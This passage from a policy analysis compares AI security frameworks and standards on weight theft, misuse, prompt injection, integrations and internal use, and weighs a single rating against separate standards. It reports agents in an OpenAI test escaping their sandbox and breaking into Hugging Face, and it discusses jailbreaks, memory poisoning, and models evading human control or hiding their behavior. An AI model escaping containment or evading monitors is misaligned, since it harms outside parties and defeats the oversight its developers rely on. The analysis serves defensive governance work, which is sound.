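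California's attorney general enforces SB 53. The law requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire an auditor.

### Company policies

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to set two standards for the company's more dangerous models, the ASL-3 Security Standard against theft and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard against misuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

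The new policy lists dangerous abilities and, for each, the argument a developer should be able to make. If a model could help someone with basic training build a known biological weapon, the developer should argue that neither using the developer's products nor stealing the model's weights would make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer would fail this test if either its filters or its theft protection were weak, even if the other were excellent.

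Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make these arguments, but says it can't commit to doing so alone. The difference between its recommendations and its own commitments is clearest for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but in its own plan it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

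In May 2025, Anthropic expanded the group of sophisticated insiders that its ASL-3 security standard does not have to protect against. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic was therefore already weighing the risk of theft against the risk of jailbreaks while its security and deployment standards were formally separate.

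The policy is strictest about internal use. Anthropic thinks that once models can automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It suggests a usage policy for staff, monitoring, and strong internal divisions. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models.

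Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the protections worked.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. One of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its safety section sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A separate security section describes protections for the weights, such as encryption and approval by more than one person, but doesn't link them to those tiers or to RAND's levels.

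The framework also states that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default," meaning they can't freely connect to outside systems. Two months later, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has independent audits under two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but the audits cover a company's overall security program and aren't designed to check whether a persistent agent can escape a test.

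The second document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, contains the company's rules for its most dangerous models. The 2025 version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High ability in biology or chemistry needs security controls, plus misuse protections if outsiders will use it. OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical model would require.

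That omission soon mattered. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching these thresholds, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its protections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

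Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called its guidelines initial and was still working on a framework to formalize them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and defenses against misuse after release. Unlike a split between security and deployment, this division makes internal use a separate category.

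#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind still separates security from deployment. In version 3.1 of its framework, the rules for internal use depend on the danger a model poses. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company requires a review of the remaining risk only before outsiders get access. It considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, the review also covers "high-risk" internal use.

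Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate its research teams. However, it can accept a lower level if that matches the security others give to similar models. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

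Of the three companies' policies, Google DeepMind's comes closest to including a specific measure against prompt injection. Its "Security Level 2+" may add a requirement to process untrusted inputs in sandboxes. This optional measure is meant to protect the weights, so it could help with a coding agent that can reach them, but the framework doesn't extend it to a customer's assistant.

### Standards for applications

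The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed overlays for AI, based on the same catalog of security controls as the draft SL5 Standard. Its August 2025 concept paper covers five situations: using an AI assistant, using a predictive model, running one agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An organization could choose controls to match how it uses or develops AI, and a customer that never sees the weights would have its own overlay. Federal agencies must use the underlying catalog, but private companies generally don't have to.

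In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it announced an initiative on standards for them.

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first is "agent goal hijack," in which an attacker redirects an agent, for example with planted text. Two other entries fit cases described earlier. Rehberger's false memories in Copilot are an example of memory poisoning, and the use of tokens stolen from Drift resembles identity and privilege abuse. The list also covers misused tools, compromised suppliers and rogue agents. It advises on prevention but sets no threshold for compliance, and nobody certifies that a product follows it.

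The European standards body ETSI has a broader baseline, EN 304 223, which is based on a British government code. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement and assign duties to both its developer and its operator. For instance, an AI system that connects to other systems should get only the permissions it needs. Developers must protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk. The standard is voluntary, though a customer could require it in a contract.

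RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2026) guides organizations that build and run AI through the successive phases of a system's life, including deployment. The introduction to the deployment phase recommends hardened APIs and isolated environments, but all six controls in the accompanying table protect the weights. Two limit who can reach the weights, one keeps them on secure servers, and three concern encryption and related methods.

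RAND matches most of these controls to "Model Theft," an entry in OWASP's older list of risks for language models. The 2025 edition has no separate entry for it. The risk of deployment can therefore mean theft of the weights in one guide and users' exposure to a manipulated model in another.

### What each document covers

The first table compares how the documents cover the five risks. Where an entry is "nothing specific", general duties might still apply, for example if a prompt injection could cause a catastrophe.

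| Document | Weight theft | Misuse through access | Prompt injection | Integrations | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Detailed objectives and controls | Must resist jailbreaks; methods optional | Only as part of a systemic risk | Tool access listed as a source of risk | Insider checks, sandboxes, lighter tests before release |
| SB 53 | Must describe protections | Must describe mitigations for catastrophic risks | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Must report risk assessments to the state |
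| Anthropic | ASL-3; SL4 recommended for stronger models | Classifiers, controlled exemptions, red-teaming | Nothing specific | Controls on outside applications, recommended against theft | Logs, monitoring and limits on staff |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Encryption, shared approval, limits on access | Monitoring, classifiers and investigations | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Sandboxes, staff screening; risk process covers some internal models |
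| Google DeepMind | SL2+ to SL4 | Safety training, monitoring, user verification | Optional sandboxes for untrusted inputs | Nothing specific | Reviews for high-risk uses |
| NIST overlays | Planned for developers | Partly, through access controls | Planned for assistants and agents | Planned for agents | Partly, through the overlay for developers |
| OWASP agentic list | No separate entry | Abuse of an agent's tools and privileges | First entry | Several entries | Rogue agents, wherever they run |
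| ETSI baseline | Protection in proportion to risk | Controls on attacks through APIs | Named as a threat | Only necessary permissions | No separate category |
| RAND lifecycle guide, deployment table | Six controls | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Staff access to weights only |

The documents also differ in whom they bind and who checks.

| Document | Status | Who must follow it | Who checks |
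|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary route to complying with a law | Companies that sign | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models |
| SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | Company policy | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, mainly on procedure |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Company document with legal force under SB 53 | OpenAI | Regulators; auditors for general security |
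| Google DeepMind | Company policy | Google DeepMind | Mainly its own governance bodies |
| NIST overlays | Proposed guidance | Nobody outside government | Whoever adopts them |
| OWASP agentic list | Community guidance | Nobody | Nobody |
| ETSI baseline | Voluntary standard | Organizations that adopt it | Assessors they choose, or their customers |
| RAND lifecycle guide | Research guidance | Nobody | Nobody |

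### Gaps in the tables

Prompt injection has the widest gap between the attention it gets and what companies must do about it. OWASP lists it first and ETSI names it, but neither can compel a company to act. The two laws can, but they cover it only if the result could be catastrophic or systemic. None of the documents sets a maximum success rate for attacks, or specifies how many attempts a tester should make and in what setting, so even the best and worst results in PromptArmor's tests would count as neither a pass nor a failure under any of them.

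The requirements for preventing misuse through access are similarly vague, since "sufficiently robust" and "acceptable" can mean whatever a company can defend to a regulator. Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold by promising that its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons will stay at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced for this purpose. A tester could check this by trying the same attacks on both versions. But the promise covers only one company and a narrow set of dangers, and matching the old classifiers might not be enough to stop new attacks.

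The binding rules mostly do not apply to the companies that control integrations. The EU Code and SB 53 put duties on the model's developer, but in a case like the Drift breach, the developer controls neither the tokens nor the permissions. Privacy and cybersecurity laws can still apply to the companies that do control them, particularly after a leak of personal data, but the guidance on how to limit an agent's credentials is voluntary.

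Laws pay more attention to companies' internal use of models than to prompt injection, but the public sees little of what companies report. California keeps the summaries it receives confidential, and companies don't have to publish their reports to the AI Office in full. Company policies also differ on when an internal model becomes dangerous enough to need extra controls. Anthropic's strictest recommendations begin when AI can automate research, while Google DeepMind starts periodic reviews earlier, once a model can hide its behavior well enough that the company can't rule out a loss of human control.

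Even for weight theft, the best-covered risk, current rules include few numbers that an assessor could check. The EU Code specifies encryption strength and how often to review access, but it gives no figure for its limit on how fast data can leave. RAND's SL3 example gives one, but no law requires it.

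## One security framework or several standards

Governments and standards bodies could close the gaps in current rules by building one framework for all five risks, with an overall rating for each AI developer, or by writing a separate standard for each risk. Most of the premises on both sides are true, so the dispute is mainly about how strongly they support each approach.

### The case for one framework

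Attackers combine routes. Whoever compromised Cline, for example, probably used planted text, then a shared cache, then a publishing credential. Gekker and colleagues want standards to cover hardware, software, suppliers and AI-specific attacks together, because an attacker can bypass a strong defense in one part of a system by going through another. An assessor who examines only one stage of a combined attack might pass a company that would fail a test of the whole attack.

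But joint testing doesn't require a joint rating. One team could follow an attack from a coding agent toward the weights and report its findings under two standards. Many attacks on applications also never involve model weights, so a test of the route from agent to weights would not cover them.

A single rating is also easier for policymakers to use. A legislator can write "SL4" into a bill, and a buyer can compare two suppliers without understanding specific attacks such as jailbreaks. One concern is that people already assume RAND's levels cover more than they do. Supporters could answer that a rating that covered all five risks would make that assumption correct, but this works only if the risks can be combined into one meaningful number.

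Separate standards can leave gaps between them. An AI company's internal coding agent might fall outside a weight standard because it is an application, and outside an application standard because no customer uses it. A single framework can also have gaps, and readers may be less likely to look for them if it seems complete.

### The case for several standards

Weight theft and attacks on deployed applications threaten different assets, such as a weight file in one case and a customer's email in the other. That difference alone is a weak argument for separate standards, because federal agencies already use one NIST catalog of controls for systems that hold very different kinds of data.

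A better argument for separate standards is that different parties are responsible for different risks. A model's developer could have done little about the Drift breach, which depended on the connector's maker and its customers. A single framework can give each party its own duties, as ETSI's baseline does for developers and operators. But each rating would then describe only one deployment, and a developer with 10,000 customers would need many ratings.

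The tests differ as well. To check protection against theft, an assessor might measure the cap on outgoing data and hire a team to try to break in. To check an email assistant, the assessor has to send it hostile text many times and count how often the attacks succeed. One certificate can still cover different tests, as it does in a vehicle inspection, where brakes and headlights are checked with different equipment. But the car has to pass every test, so good brakes can't make up for broken headlights.

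The risks also change at different speeds. The draft SL5 Standard starts with buildings and chips that take years to prepare, while a prompt injection score may be wrong after the next model update. One framework could revise its chapters on different schedules, but its overall grade would go out of date as soon as the fastest-changing chapter did.

Advocates of several standards also argue that a single grade doesn't show which protection is weak. Thiergart and colleagues' construction rules for an SL5 building depend on whether the company mainly fears theft of weights and keys or also fears sabotage and the theft of research, so even two buildings with the same SL5 label could be built to different rules.

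### Precedents from computer security

#### One ladder for secrecy

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), commonly called the Orange Book, is the best-known single scale of security levels. The *Orange Book Appendices* (1985) list its seven classes, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (verified design).

The security classes were mostly about secrecy. A C2 system had to control and record each user's access to files. From B1 upward, the system also had to label data by sensitivity and stop people from reading anything above their clearance. The higher classes required stronger evidence that these controls worked. There was no class for a bank that wanted equally strong evidence that nobody could falsify its accounts.

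Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that the main security concern in business is integrity, and that it needs different mechanisms from secrecy. To protect secrecy, a military system can compare a reader's clearance with a document's label. In a company, a clerk may be allowed to see the accounts, so the system has to control how the clerk changes them. For instance, it might allow changes only through a program that records a matching debit and credit, and require one employee to order goods and another to approve payment.

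Clark and Wilson's argument for separate mechanisms applies well to AI. A cap on outgoing data helps keep weights secret, but an agent with permission to use a company's accounts needs limits on what it can do with them. One standard could still contain both kinds of mechanism.

Their paper prompted several organizations to hold a workshop in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One sponsor was the National Computer Security Center, the government body in charge of the Orange Book. The US National Academies later judged that the Orange Book's shortcomings made it "only an interim stage."

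#### One catalog with many profiles

The Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book with a more flexible design. A group of buyers or experts can choose requirements from one large catalog to assemble a *protection profile* for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. A firewall then doesn't have to meet requirements written for a smart card, but evaluators can use the same vocabulary for both.

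The Common Criteria also kept a numeric grade, the *evaluation assurance level*. It runs from 1 to 7 and measures how thoroughly evaluators checked a product against its stated requirements, not how demanding those requirements were. Windows 2000 earned level 4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions. A buyer who saw only the 4 could easily have thought it meant protection against determined attackers. Separate profiles therefore don't prevent this misunderstanding if people quote the number without the profile.

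#### Three ratings, and then the highest

US agencies rate their systems under FIPS 199, which is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. An agency estimates separately how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates each as low, moderate or high. For a public flood-warning website, the result might be:

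{(confidentiality, low), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}

The warnings are public, so disclosure hardly matters, but a false warning or an outage could kill people.

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, then reduces the three ratings to the highest one, a rule called the *high-water mark*. The flood site therefore counts as a high-impact system. The agency starts with the controls for such systems, including some that protect secrets the site doesn't have, and has to justify removing the ones it doesn't need.

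The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for US national security systems, rejected this last step. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate because this makes the choice of controls more specific and leaves less to adjust afterward. Its tables mark whether each control serves confidentiality, integrity, availability or more than one of these. An agency can therefore choose strong integrity controls for the flood site without also choosing every strong confidentiality control.

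Another reason FIPS 200 is a poor model for rating AI developers is that its levels describe how much protection a system needs, while RAND's describe how much a company has achieved. Taking the highest level errs on the side of caution when the levels describe needs. For achieved protection, the cautious choice is the lowest rating, because taking the highest would let excellent theft protection conceal a dangerous email assistant.

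#### A rating with seven parts

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, has security levels that resemble RAND's. According to *IEC 62443*, a guide by the software company itemis, they run from SL1, for accidental misuse, to SL4, for attackers with a state's resources. The scales are different, so "SL4" doesn't mean the same thing for a factory as for an AI company. Each IEC 62443 rating is also a *vector*, a list of numbers with one entry for each of seven requirements.

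The IEC (2019), the international body that publishes the standards, lists the requirements as identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. It separates use control from confidentiality, much as the critics of weight security levels want. A pump controller might need level 3 for use control but level 1 for confidentiality, because its pressure readings are not secret.

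The levels also apply to parts of a plant. The owner divides the plant into *zones* (groups of equipment with similar risks) and *conduits* (the communications between zones). IEC guidance calls for a risk assessment and target levels for each zone and conduit. This is a sensible way to address gaps, because each connection between zones gets its own assessment. At an AI company, the path from a coding agent's workspace to the weight enclave could be a conduit.

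The drawback is the amount of detail. A plant with ten zones would have 70 numbers before anyone rated the conduits, and few executives or legislators would read them all.

### One developer's rating, written both ways

Suppose Developer A protects its model weights very well against theft but sells an assistant that often follows instructions attackers plant in the text it reads. Developer B has the opposite strengths. The table gives each developer an invented score from 1 to 5 for every risk, based on the most capable attacker the developer can usually stop. The integrations score covers only connectors the developer runs itself.

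| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 4 | 1 |
| Misuse through accounts | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 4 |
| Compromised integrations | 3 | 2 |
| Internal misuse | 2 | 3 |
| **Single rating: highest score** | **4** | **4** |
| **Single rating: average score** | **2.4** | **2.4** |
| **Single rating: lowest score** | **1** | **1** |

The two developers get the same overall rating under all three rules, but a hospital choosing an email assistant should prefer B and a government worried about foreign spies should prefer A. The full list, (4, 2, 1, 3, 2) or (1, 2, 4, 2, 3), is hardly longer and gives both buyers the information they need.

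The rule also affects what a company has a reason to fix. If the highest score counts, A can ignore its assistant. If the scores are averaged, A can offset the assistant's low score by improving something cheaper, even though an attacker who sends a hostile email faces only the assistant. If the lowest score counts, A has a strong reason to fix the assistant, but gets no credit for any other improvement until it does.

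Even with the full list, a 3 for integrations and a 3 for theft may not prevent the same amount of harm. Experts have defined levels for weight theft, but someone would still have to define them for the other four rows. Policymakers could still get a simple answer if a law set a minimum for each row, because a developer would either meet all of them or not. The minimums could differ, so a company whose models are no better than public ones might need only a 1 for theft.

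### A shared scale of attackers with separate ladders

RAND has already tried a compromise between one framework and several standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a scale for protecting *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. They kept the five attacker categories from the 2024 report but defined new levels of defense. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely.

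The team needed a new set of security levels because insights leak in different ways from model weights. A valuable insight may be in a document, on a laptop and in an engineer's memory, and a colleague can reveal it in a sentence or two at a party. The team lists 44 attack routes. Most come from the earlier report, and six are new, including leaks through former employees and through people who look over a researcher's shoulder. The main defense is to divide the information so that few people know all of it.

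The security levels for weights and for insights are similar at the low end but diverge higher up. The first insight level adds only four measures to those for weights, such as monitoring software on important computers. The fifth insight level includes living quarters on site and a ban on remote work with the most sensitive insights.

In the team's example, a company might choose weight level 4 and insight level 2 if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. The two ratings are separate but not independent, because each insight level includes the measures from the matching weight level. Choosing weight level 2 and insight level 4 would therefore make little sense.

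Standards for prompt injection and misuse could reuse the attacker categories from weight theft. An assessor could test whether someone with $1,000 and several days can hijack an assistant, or measure how many hours an expert needs to get forbidden help from a model. But these standards shouldn't require the measures used to protect weights, because a company that runs an email assistant on a public model has no weights to keep secret.

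RAND's categories fit AI agents least well. Gekker and colleagues observe that agents inside a company combine the broad access of an insider with the scale of an outside attack. An agent can run thousands of attempts in parallel without getting tired, though it can't plug in a USB drive or follow someone through a locked door. RAND defines its categories in terms of people, months and dollars, which would be a poor way to describe the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test. A scale for internal use would work better if it described an agent's access and abilities.

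Separate standards would still need rules for where they affect each other. CNSS tables put a check mark beside any security control that could harm privacy, such as video surveillance, and a system's owner must consult the privacy official before using it. AI standards could flag conflicts between theft protection and monitoring in the same way. For example, a company would have to consult its monitoring team before removing a model's written reasoning from its output.

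### One agenda for both goals

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether experts can consider theft and use control together without merging them. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, just ahead of *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to protect weights, code and data while a chip is using them.

To produce the ranking, the team interviewed five of the 30 experts it had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. The 14 workshop participants, who came from industry, government and civil society, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The team then converted the ratings to points (100 for a 5, 10 for a 4, 1 for a 3, 0 for a 2 and −10 for a 1) and averaged them. Agent permissions scored 46.00 and confidential computing 42.73.

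This conversion had a large effect. Participants could skip projects, and the published averages and standard deviations make it possible to work out the votes:

| | Votes of 5 | Votes of 4 | Votes of 3 | Converted average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |

Confidential computing scores slightly higher on the original scale, and a single 5 in place of a 4 would have put it ahead on the converted scale too. The conversion is defensible because the team based it on the wording of the scoring guide. But the evidence shows only that this group considered both projects very important, not that either matters more.

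The study also has a score for cost-effectiveness:

average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

Seven more experts estimated the effort, and researchers counted the existing projects. Methods for assessing AI companies and systems scored 1.74 and technical security standards 0.54, while agent permissions (0.03) and confidential computing (0.02) scored near the bottom. These scores suggest that better assessments are a good investment whether or not they lead to a single rating.

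Some of the authors would profit from that investment. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI companies, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, and according to the disclosure, permission frameworks could expand its market. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The workshop participants, rather than the authors alone, determined the importance scores, but they were recruited through professional networks in AI security and may share the authors' general outlook.

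### Whether the goals compete for the same budget

An agenda can list two projects as important without indicating which one a company should give up. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage argues that the main drawback of security at AI companies is that it slows work. When a company limits who can access the weights, fewer employees can contribute to some projects, and when it divides up its research secrets, fewer people can spot a mistake. He thinks no company could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research, because its competitors are only months behind.

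Brundage would concentrate on weights because, like RAND, he considers them easier to protect than research secrets, and he suspects that protecting a large share of those secrets would cost too much. He is writing only about information security, not misuse, but his reasoning helps with the wider question of whether to use one security framework or several standards.

Theft protection and control of internal agents compete if the main drawback of security measures is that they slow work down. RAND's fourth security level bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Requiring people to approve an agent's risky commands also slows programmers down, and staff might look for ways around both rules if a company imposed them at once. Filters on customers' requests compete less directly, since their main drawbacks are refused requests and lost sales.

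Some investments help against both weight theft and internal misuse. Brundage wants governments and charities to pay for open designs that let employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy its weights. If staff had to go through such a system, the company could also record their requests and limit each person to approved projects. Brundage's other priority, confidential computing, is more specialized and mainly helps against theft.

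This argument supports coordination more than it supports a single grade. Whoever writes a theft standard has little reason to count the hours it takes away from monitoring agents, and whoever writes an agent standard has little reason to count the hours it takes away from preventing theft. A joint committee could compare those lost hours and remove duplicate requirements, while still publishing a separate rating for each risk. Brundage also points out that nobody knows how cheap strong security could become until companies try it and share the results, so the committee would need to revise its estimates often.
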